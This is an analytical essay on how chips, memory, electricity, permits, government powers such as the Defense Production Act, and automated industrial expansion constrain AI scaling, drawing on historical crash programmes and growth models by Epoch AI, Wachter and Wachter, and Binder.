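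Some vaccine factories existed only because rich countries had paid before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which makes it harder to say that these countries simply took doses that others could have had. The Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy's *Why States should invest in vaccine capacity* credits early government intervention for the lead of the United States and Britain in supply. But once the doses existed, giving more of them to old people and health workers in poor countries would probably have saved more lives than giving them to healthy young adults in rich ones. Most countries vaccinated old people and health workers first within their own borders.

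### Well-funded programmes that failed

All three programmes are famous because they succeeded, so they are good evidence that successful projects can need huge resources, but they tell us little about how often projects with huge resources succeed. In each case, the key idea also existed before the main spending began. Physicists had split uranium, Fleming had found the mould that produces penicillin, and vaccine researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and learning how to deliver genetic instructions to cells.

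The American "war on cancer" began without an equivalent idea. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years, before adjusting for inflation. Yet the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing population, kept rising until 1991. Smoking explains much of the rise, and doctors became far better at treating some cancers, including childhood leukaemia. But the programme missed its original aim largely because scientists didn't understand the disease. Researchers didn't show until 1976 that normal cells contain genes that can drive cancer when they change, and drugs designed to act on the products of such genes reached patients around 2000.

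The search for an AIDS vaccine is a similar case. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and charities went on to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the search, but forty years later no regulator had approved one. The virus mutates quickly and hides inside the body's own cells. Nobody has found a reliable way round these problems, so building factories early would not have helped.

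Even the penicillin programme had an expensive failure, its attempt to make the drug synthetically. According to HistoryNet, the War Production Board spent heavily on this work, but chemists didn't achieve a practical laboratory synthesis until 1957, and fermentation remained cheaper.

Well-funded programmes can also disappoint for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. After the 1973 oil crisis, the United States raised its spending on energy research to an average of $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980, in 2008 dollars. That matched the average for the Apollo moon programme and exceeded the $4 billion a year for the bomb. The Congressional Research Service reports that people have generally judged the energy programme less successful than either. Its goals sometimes conflicted, and it depended on private buyers wanting the results, which they had less reason to do when oil prices fell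 in the 1980s. The government was the customer for the bomb and the moon landings, and governments also bought most of the early penicillin and Covid-19 vaccines.

Cancer and HIV research is probably the best evidence that more intelligence could help a great deal, since laboratories had money but lacked the crucial ideas. But more thinking alone might not have produced those ideas much sooner. Cancer researchers in the 1970s had no fast way to read the genes in a tumour, so even a brilliant theorist would have had to wait for better instruments and the experiments they made possible.

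## Who decides what is built for AI now

Governments paid for the atomic bomb and bought most of the early penicillin and Covid-19 vaccines. Private companies make most of the equivalent decisions about AI. They get chips, buildings and electricity by outbidding other users, or by paying for new capacity before they have customers for it. They also depend on public bodies for some things money alone can't buy, such as building permits and grid connections.

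### Memory chips for the highest bidder

Makers of AI servers compete with makers of phones and laptops for memory chips. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers. AI processors use a form called high-bandwidth memory, a stack of DRAM chips that passes data to the processor very quickly. AI companies pay so much for it that the three manufacturers have moved production towards AI servers. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

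Consumers lose more memory in this shift than AI gains. Micron estimates that HBM takes about three times as many silicon wafers as the same amount of ordinary memory. When a factory switches wafers from laptop memory to HBM, AI servers therefore gain only about a third as much memory as laptop makers lose.

Memory prices rose very fast. Early in 2026, the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by more than 90% in a single quarter. Another research firm, IDC, forecast that phone makers would ship about 13% fewer phones in 2026 than in 2025. Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost.

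The shortage will probably last until new factories open. Micron expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026, and its new plant in Idaho was due to produce its first wafers in mid-2027. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, expected no relief before 2028.

This is an allocation limit for a phone maker, since the production lines exist but are making something else. Manufacturers can't add many wafers before the new plants open, so for all buyers together it is closer to a physical limit. Servers came before phones because AI companies could pay more than people who buy cheap phones, not because any official decided it.

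### Spending before the customers arrive

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the five companies' capital spending. The 2026 figures come mostly from the companies' own forecasts, and the 2027 figures are Wachter and Wachter's estimates.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
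|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending ($ billion) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Compared with US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The percentages are approximate because the companies also build abroad and the totals include things like Amazon's warehouses, but the boom is still much larger relative to the economy than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. Plans have grown since the paper came out. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon would spend $220 billion that year instead of $200 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to $195–205 billion. Those two changes alone bring the 2026 total to about $795 billion.

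Spending on this scale makes sense only if the companies expect AI to earn far more than it did a few years ago. Wachter and Wachter try to work out how much more. They assume that companies keep adding data centres until the last one only just earns back its cost. In their model, if AI becomes m times as productive, companies then want m times as much AI equipment. The calculation has four steps:

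1. The companies spent $155 billion in 2022, which the model treats as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
2. In the first year of the boom, they replace a quarter of that old stock and buy enough new equipment to reach m times as much.
3. In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Their total spending over the four years is therefore 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m] billion dollars.
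4. The companies' actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which gives m ≈ 2.7.

The companies are therefore behaving as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive. If the true gain is smaller, some of their data centres will lose money. Even with no further gains, in the model, AI adds 5 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. That is far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu expected in 2024, when he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

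This calculation measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Telecoms companies in the 1990s laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. The AI companies may also be building too much because each hopes to win most of the market. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company as if that company expected to be the only survivor, and they still get a multiple of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Oracle may be building for customers it hopes to take from Amazon, which would require no gain in productivity.

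Their forecasts become much more speculative after 2027. They assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029, and the same again in 2030. If both jumps happen, the extra growth by 2030 reaches 58 percentage points. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty rather than deriving it from the investment data, so the top of the range is weak evidence of what companies expect. If neither jump happens, AI investment in the model later settles at about $441 billion a year, less than half the estimate for 2027. Chipmakers and builders would then have a lot of spare capacity for other customers.

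Wachter and Wachter's model barely accounts for scarce factories. It adds AI's output to the output of everything else, so slow industries can't hold AI back as the weak links do in Jones and Tonetti's work. The model allows for such bottlenecks only through the chance that further jumps never come. Wachter and Wachter leave modeling the lead times for equipment and power to later research.

Companies can also build too little. Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter of 2026, according to remarks by Amodei that the French technology site Clubic reported in May. At that rate, usage roughly triples in three months, while the planned capacity grows about 1.8 times. If capacity had exactly matched demand at the start of January and then grown as planned, it would have met only about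 60% of demand by the end of March.

Anthropic had good reasons to be cautious. Amodei explained on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for demand that arrived a year late. Building too little is less dangerous because the company only loses sales. Amazon can survive a larger mistake than Anthropic can, which is one reason the richest companies decide so much of what gets built.

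### Votes, permits and grid connections

Even a company with plenty of chips needs a site with enough power to run them. By late 2025, companies had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large new users, mostly data centres. The grid's record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Many of these requests were speculative, since developers often apply in several places and build in only one.

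In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. A pause like this can delay a project that already has money, chips and land. It keeps more of the existing electricity supply available to households and factories, but doesn't add to that supply. It could even help the most serious developers later if officials use the time to clear duplicate requests from the queue.

Voters have also started to make these decisions directly. In November 2026 they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

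Congress is considering ways to speed up construction and make data centres pay more for it. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct the energy regulator to protect other customers from the cost of powering data centres. A House bill would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. The states may act first, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress and six more governorships in November, and many candidates had promised to deal with data centres.

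A refused permit is an allocation limit that a higher bid may not remove. A data centre can outbid a factory for electricity, but neighbours whose bills rise get none of that money. Companies might meet less opposition if they paid for the extra power lines and generators themselves. They could probably afford this, because power stations for even an enormous cluster would cost far less than its chips.

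### What the Defense Production Act allows

The US government can also tell companies which orders to fill first. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the three parts that remain of a law Congress passed during the Korean War:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and put them ahead of others. Priority ratings come under this part.
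- Title III lets the government pay companies to expand capacity, through grants, loans or promises to buy.
- Title VII lets it demand information from businesses, make agreements with industry and block some corporate deals.

The original act was stronger. In 1953 Congress let the power to requisition property expire, along with powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

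The government first used the Defense Production Act on AI companies to get information. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the Biden administration would require developers to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the executive order behind this requirement in January 2025. In February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

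Later in 2026 the Trump administration used the act to pay for energy projects from a $1 billion fund that Congress had created in July 2025, as Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports. In one finding the president declared transformers, power lines and other grid equipment essential to national defence, and another finding covered natural gas. The Energy Department then offered up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, which should carry another 290 megawatts after two years of work. It also set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power stations.

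These sums are tiny compared with private investment. The five companies' forecast spending for 2026 is about $2 billion a day, so the whole fund would cover about half a day. A small grant could still matter if it removed a bottleneck, such as a missing power line. But politics seems to have influenced some of the funding choices. Roll Call reports that officials announced several projects alongside Republican candidates in competitive races, two or three weeks before the November elections.

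None of these actions moved chips from one buyer to another, though a priority rating on an order for AI processors could do so.

Most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, though contracts that already have ratings continue, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The act was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law moved that date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

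Congress therefore has to act by 11 December to avoid another lapse. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), one likely outcome is another temporary extension of government funding and expiring programmes, perhaps into January or March 2027. Some members wanted a longer renewal, and Palmer (2026) proposed extending the act to 2031 in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Another proposal, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026), would limit government control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. A large national AI project might need priority for longer than that.

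### How China divides its chips

Chinese officials intervene more directly in who gets chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a shortage of advanced chips had led the government to intervene in how SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, distributes its output. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI processors, got priority.

The government also steers demand. Reuters reported the same month that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders for them. The rule guarantees Chinese chipmakers a market, which may encourage them to build more factories, but in the meantime it worsens the shortage of domestic chips.

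The state has put Huawei first in line for SMIC's advanced chips, but SMIC's output is still limited because export controls prevent it from buying extreme-ultraviolet machines. Other Chinese chip designers that depend on SMIC's advanced lines probably get fewer chips as a result. Huawei also has to divide its own share between AI chips and phone processors, which come from similar production lines.

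### An AI Manhattan Project in numbers

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop human-level AI. In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated what such a project could achieve if it had ample money and political support, and took over private companies' computing power.

Epoch AI first considered two levels of annual spending: $122 billion, which would match the Manhattan Project, and about $244 billion, which would match the Apollo moon programme's peak share of GDP (0.8%). It used the larger figure and assumed the spending would last three years.

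Next it worked out how many chips this would buy. It assumed that 80% of the money would go on hardware, that a dollar would initially buy 22 billion operations per second, and that this would improve by 30% a year. The project would end up with chips capable of

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 22 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.

A training run would use them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed they would average 40% of their theoretical maximum speed. It then doubled the result because AI training can use less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. This gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

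Epoch AI checked this against Nvidia's expected sales. If a national project took over most of the AI chips in the United States, it would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI's final estimate was a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took and 500 times as many as the largest run up to mid-2025. It thought this would put AI about two years ahead of schedule.

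Epoch AI estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power and that American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. That estimate of power demand relies heavily on chips becoming more efficient, since 27 million actual H100s would draw about 34 gigawatts. It may also be too low, because Epoch AI includes the 40% figure in its power assumptions, but a chip doing 40% of its theoretical work can still draw most of its full power.

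The legal assumptions look optimistic too. Epoch AI's idea of requisitioning electricity seems to rely on an authority that the Defense Production Act lost in 1953. The government could probably still use a priority rating to make a power company serve the project first.

Private companies have since gone far beyond the spending Epoch AI imagined:

| | Epoch AI's national project | Five largest private builders |
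|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2026 | $244 billion | $755 billion |
| Compared with GDP | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Three-year total | $732 billion | $2,226 billion (2025–27) |

Amazon may spend $617 billion over those three years, though some of that will go on warehouses. By Epoch AI's formula, the five companies' combined spending would buy enough chips for a run of about 4 × 10²⁹ operations, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for the national project. The true figure would be lower because the companies also build other things, and equipment they pay for in late 2027 will arrive later.

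No company is close to doing such a run, because the chips are spread across many owners and sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 0.95 gigawatts. A single 7.4-gigawatt site would be nearly eight times as large. Since so much private money is already available, a national project could help mainly by bringing chips together. Epoch AI thought that pooling the existing chips alone would bring forward the growth in training runs by about a year.

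Pooling the chips wouldn't remove every delay. Epoch AI acknowledges that a thousandfold increase would require smaller trial runs first, which take time. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project but also cut off the chips the project would need.

### What other users would lose

A national training run that used nearly all the country's AI chips for 100 days would leave very few for anyone else. Businesses that rely on AI to write software or answer customers would have to stop doing so or find a foreign supplier. AI companies would also lose most of the computing power they use for experiments. The national project could therefore slow down the research needed to decide what to train next.

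The government could instead use only half of the chips for 200 days. It could do the same amount of training and leave the other half for customers and experiments, but the run would finish about three months later. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how urgent the project is and how much people would lose without their usual AI services.

The electricity would also come from other users, unless new power stations supplied it. Running at 7.4 gigawatts for a year would use about as much electricity as six million American homes. Epoch AI expected that local people would barely notice, because power stations further away could make up the difference. That spreads the loss over more people, but on a very hot day the whole region may have little to spare. New gas plants would avoid this problem, but they would take turbines that other buyers are waiting for, and a priority rating would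 push those buyers further back in the queue.

It is harder to say how much the private boom takes from the rest of the economy. Subtracting AI spending from total private fixed investment in Wachter and Wachter's figures leaves about $5.0 trillion of other investment in 2025 and $4.7 trillion in 2026. But they assumed that total investment would grow at a steady rate, so any jump in AI spending has to reduce everything else. Some of the money may instead come from abroad or from profits that companies would otherwise have paid to shareholders. The memory shortage is better evidence that AI is taking resources from other users, because the same wafers can't go into both a phone and a server.

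### Whether a national project is needed

Supporters of a national project argue that private companies can't solve some problems on their own. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an Alexander Hamilton Society essay by political science student Benson Pham, points out that data centres in some areas wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Companies can't approve transmission lines or license nuclear plants, and no single company has enough reason to pay for benefits such as deterring China.

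Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). The consortium would coordinate permits and power, pay for research that no company would fund alone, and make companies compete for federal support. Companies would hold most of the board seats and match the government's money, and Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years. It would complement the Genesis Mission, which the government launched in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' computers and data. Trump's order compared the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission doesn't take over private companies' chips.

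Pham cites SEMATECH as one model to follow. It was a research group that 14 American chip companies and the government set up in 1987 in response to Japanese competition, with the companies and the government each paying half of its $200 million annual budget. Pham credits it with restoring the US lead in chips. Even if that is right, SEMATECH is weak evidence about building power stations, because it coordinated research and its budget was thousands of times smaller than today's AI spending.

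His other model, the War Production Board, is a less encouraging example than he suggests. American arms output rose sharply, but the Board struggled for more than a year to stop the armed forces from ordering more than factories could make.

Pham proposes independent audits and competitive contracts to answer the objection that companies would capture the programme for their own benefit. But he also wants to spread its projects across many congressional districts to help the consortium survive politically. That would give members of Congress a reason to protect projects that bring money to their voters, even if those projects don't help AI. The energy grants of October 2026 suggest how this could happen.

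CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, argues more narrowly that the Army could speed up contracts, protect data centres from spies and send Reserve and National Guard units for short periods to help build them. The extra builders would help where labour is short, but they couldn't make transformers or memory chips, so the effect would depend on which input was the bottleneck at each site.

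Private companies already spend three times as much as the Apollo-sized version of a national project would, which is the simplest argument against one. Pham worries about a Chinese state fund worth $138 billion, but that money has to last twenty years. Spread evenly, it is about $7 billion a year, or roughly 1% of what the five American companies plan to spend in 2026. China has other public and private sources of money, so this comparison understates its effort. Still, the fund gives little reason to think that American companies need a huge federal budget to keep up.

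The government could remove particular obstacles without taking over the companies. It could speed up permits, pay for power lines or guarantee to buy transformers from a new factory. If it wanted more control, it could regulate the companies or offer them help with security in return for a say in their decisions. Governments and armies took a strong interest in electricity, aircraft and the internet, but they never put any of these industries entirely into a single secret project.

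AI may be different because the most powerful systems need huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. That gives governments a choke point, much as uranium enrichment did for nuclear weapons. If officials believed AI was about to give one country a decisive military advantage, they might take control of the chips quickly. Seizing the chips would gain them less if smaller clusters could soon do the same work, because rivals could then catch up without those chips.

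Concentrating the chips would also be technically risky, because a flaw in the method might waste months if most of the country's computing power went into one training run. The Manhattan Project built several rival plants because nobody knew which would work. A national AI project could likewise split its chips among several teams, but it would then look more like the competing companies it had replaced.

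## How fast automated industry could expand

A shortage of chips, ships or gas turbines holds AI back only until someone makes more of them. People who expect very fast progress argue that AI could increase production itself, first by getting more out of existing factories and later by running robots that build new ones. If they are right, even a severe physical limit might last only a few years.

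### Getting more out of existing plants

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar begin with the period before robots can do most physical work. AI could still watch human workers through cameras, advise each of them on what to do next and plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this might raise physical output about tenfold:

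| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| More people doing manual work | about 2 times |
| Together | about 10 times |

The figure for workers draws on studies in which the best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The figure for organisations comes from comparing top firms with average ones. The extra manual workers would mostly be office staff whose jobs AI had taken over.

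A tenfold increase looks too optimistic. Top firms may do better partly because they have newer machines or a better location, and AI advice can't provide either. The new manual workers would also need machines. The Apache helicopter factory, for example, could raise output by only about half before it reached the limits of its buildings and tools. Better management could bring large gains in factories that stand idle at night or waste a lot of material, but it would do less for factories already short of machines.

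This gain would also come only once. After every factory was well run, more output would require more factories.

### Machines that make more machines

Extra machines are of little use today without extra people to run them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives this as one reason Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. He adds that most of their investment only replaces things that have worn out. Under full automation, factories could make the workers as well as the machines, so industry could reinvest nearly everything it made.

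Imagine an economy with two industries, steel and machines. Producing $1 of either good a year requires $1 worth of machines, and each $1 of new machines also uses 50 cents of steel. With $150 million of machines, this economy could use $100 million of them to build more machines and the other $50 million to make the steel. Its stock of machines would then grow by $100 million a year, a rate of 0.67 a year, but households would get nothing. If half the machines made refrigerators for households instead, the rate would fall to 0.33.

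The higher figure, which assumes everything is reinvested, is this economy's self-reproduction rate. Output that grows continuously at a rate g doubles every 0.69/g years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), so at a rate of 0.67 it doubles in just over a year.

In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries. He uses the government's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, such as the ore and electricity that go into aluminium. He combines them with data on each industry's machines and buildings, and looks for a rate g at which

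x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. A gives the materials that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D gives the equipment it wears out, and B gives the machines and buildings it needs. Output has to cover materials, replacements and growth, with nothing left for households. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow at the same rate, and no other mix can sustain faster growth. In that mix, construction makes up about 20% of output instead of 5%, and machinery 17% instead of 1%.

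In Binder's calculation, robots and computers replace the workers. He assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees, because it can work day and night, and that $425,000 of data-centre equipment supplies enough computing power to replace about 130 workers. The table shows how the yearly growth rate falls as he makes the calculation more realistic. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

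| Assumption added | Factories run as now | Round-the-clock staffing | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to build | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Households consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

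Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Before subtracting household consumption, its self-reproduction rate would be 0.59 to 0.95 a year, so output would double in 9 to 14 months. After subtracting household consumption, doubling would take about 1.2 to 2.2 years.

The result doesn't depend much on American data. Binder repeated the simplest version of the calculation for 18 rich countries and excluded two with unreliable figures. The growth rate for the other 16 averaged 0.54 a year, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The result also holds up fairly well if robots and computing are expensive. If both cost ten times as much as he expects, the rate with round-the-clock staffing and no construction delays falls from 0.79 to 0.46, which still means doubling in 18 months.

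The columns for longer hours are less reliable. The round-the-clock figures rely on a survey of how much factories could produce in an emergency, and such estimates can be too high, as Cancian and colleagues suspected of some American weapons plants. Binder also says he wrote the technical appendices with heavy help from AI and that they are less polished than the main text.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that robots could initially double in about a year. They start with American manufacturers, which produce about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of physical capital. That ratio suggests a doubling time of two years, which they shorten because AI could run the factories better. They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting this method, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

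### What delays do to growth

In Binder's table, construction delays reduce growth more than the cost of robots does. A simple formula shows why. Suppose that each dollar of machines and buildings produces k dollars of new ones a year, but these take L years to come into use. The stock K then grows by whatever it produced L years earlier:

dK/dt = k·K(t − L)

If the stock grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of e^(−gL). Its growth, g·K, must therefore equal k·K·e^(−gL), and dividing both sides by K gives

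g = k·e^(−gL)

Since g appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value for g, put it into the right-hand side and repeat with the result until it stops changing. The table shows this for k = 0.8, which is close to Binder's round-the-clock rate before delays, and for machines that are twice as productive.

| Delay L | Growth when k = 0.8 | Growth when k = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
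| None | 0.80 (doubles in 10 months) | 1.60 (5 months) |
| 6 months | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.98 (8 months) |
| 1 year | 0.49 (17 months) | 0.75 (11 months) |
| 2 years | 0.38 (22 months) | 0.54 (15 months) |

Cutting the delay from two years to six months speeds up growth slightly more than doubling the machines' output does. An AI system that helped builders finish sooner might therefore do more for growth than one that designed better machines.

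L is the average delay between spending a dollar on capital and being able to use that capital. Builders spend the money gradually, so L is about half the construction time. Binder's headline figures assume an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, so a typical factory would take about a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in less time than that, but TSMC needed three and a half years in Arizona. If the average delay were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year. Industry would still double in about 18 months, so long construction times alone wouldn't rule out very fast growth.

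### Starting from today's economy

All of these rates assume that industry already has the right mix of factories. To see how long it might take to get there, suppose investors divert a share s of today's yearly output Y into a new, fully automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at its self-reproduction rate g, so its capital K changes by

dK/dt = g·K + s·Y

If it starts with nothing, it has built up K = (s·Y/g)·(e^(gt) − 1) after t years. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output requires v units of capital, this happens when K = v·Y. Setting the two expressions for K equal and solving for the time gives

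T = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·v/s)

With v = 3, the formula gives these times:

| Share of output diverted | g = 0.6 | g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 15.0 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 22.7 years |

The United States spends about 13% of its output on buildings and equipment, so diverting much more than that to the new sector would mean consuming less. Investing 1% instead of 13% would make the wait for the doubling only about twice as long, because the new sector soon makes much more capital than it receives from outside.

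The formula is too optimistic because it lets investors buy whatever they need from the first day. A country that makes few machine tools can't suddenly supply thousands of automated factories. Binder therefore built a fuller model with 71 industries, in which each industry can grow only as fast as the others supply it and households keep consuming as much as they do now.

Binder uses energy as a rough measure of the whole economy, since every industry needs it and power stations are slow to expand. He summarizes his results as electricity generation doubling in about four years and then again in another two. For example, with a savings rate of 50% and an average delay of half a year, energy output first doubles in 4.3 years and then again in another 2.3. If people save only 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Most of the combinations Binder finds plausible give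 a first doubling time of four to five years.

Raising the savings rate above about 70% would not make automated industry expand faster. People could give up restaurant meals, but restaurants can't make steel presses, so the few factories that can would still need time to multiply. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment for their materials would save a few months at most, because most are in use and many of the buildings are homes.

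Energy output that doubles in 4.3 years grows by about 17% a year. That is far faster than rich countries have grown before, but below the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu used to define explosive growth. Growth passes 30% only during the second doubling. So even in a model built to show how fast industry could grow, factories and power stations stay scarce for several years after full automation.

Expansion could also be slower than this in the first years. In the model, a planner divides every material perfectly among 71 industries, whereas the War Production Board struggled for over a year to balance the demands of a few armed services. AI could probably plan better than the Board did, but the first automated factories would be unfamiliar, and even Ford took three years to get Willow Run to full speed.

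### How much faster it could go

Binder's first estimates keep today's production methods, which suit expensive workers and low interest rates. When he let the methods change, he put the self-reproduction rate between 1 and 2 a year, so industry would double every four to eight months. Four changes account for most of the gain:

- Automated firms would not need offices, payroll departments or lunches for miners.
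- AI could run average plants more like the best ones.
- Firms could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when industry doubles every year.
- Cheap robots would make simpler methods attractive. Many old factories used more workers and less machinery for the same output, and the American self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947 as firms replaced people with machines.

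Binder is most confident about removing offices and other things that only human workers need. He expects a fairly small gain from better management. In his data, a plant near the top of its industry makes about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. Davidson and Hadshar expect a much larger, threefold gain from better-run organisations.

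His other figures rely on guesses about how flimsy equipment can be and how easily robots can replace machinery. He could compare old and new methods for only 97 of the 398 industries. He also didn't recalculate how quickly the faster economy would use up ores and fuel.

A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers how fast physics would allow industry to grow with much better technology. It starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to generate the energy used to make it. If solar panels take a year to do this, an economy that runs on them can't grow faster than a continuous rate of 100% a year, even if nothing else limits it.

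Binder designs a minimal solar power system with very thin panels that last only a year. He calculates that the system, including its power lines, transport and the factories that make it, could double in ten days to a month. But this limit applies only to power equipment. In his model of today's industry, making all energy free raises the self-reproduction rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then become the bottleneck. The design also needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. His work is good evidence that energy need not limit growth forever, but much weaker evidence that the whole economy could double in weeks.

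Davidson and Hadshar also think that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. They base this on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. These examples show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but animals, unlike robots, can reproduce without chip factories.

### How many robots could factories make by 2030?

These models barely address where the first few million robots would come from. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) look at the factories and parts needed to make them. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand is then almost unlimited. They leave out any help robots could give in building more robots, and they assume that ordinary engineers and managers run everything.

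Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. To estimate how quickly that number could rise, Denain and Rivière looked at how fast output of other products grew when demand suddenly jumped. The table shows how many times larger output became each year.

| Product | Before the jump in demand | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
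| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 |
| US and European artillery shells, since 2022 | about 1 | 1.7 |

If robots followed the most comparable cases, factories could be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Production could grow faster than that because useful robots might be worth far more to buyers than any product in the table, or more slowly because the wartime expansions happened under governments that could order whole industries to change what they made.

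Denain and Rivière then checked this range against what production would need. With plenty of money, a new robot factory might take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant could take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Of a humanoid robot's parts, precision reducers are likely to run short first. These are gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if every reducer went into humanoids, the world's current output would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10 to 30 times if demand were strong enough.

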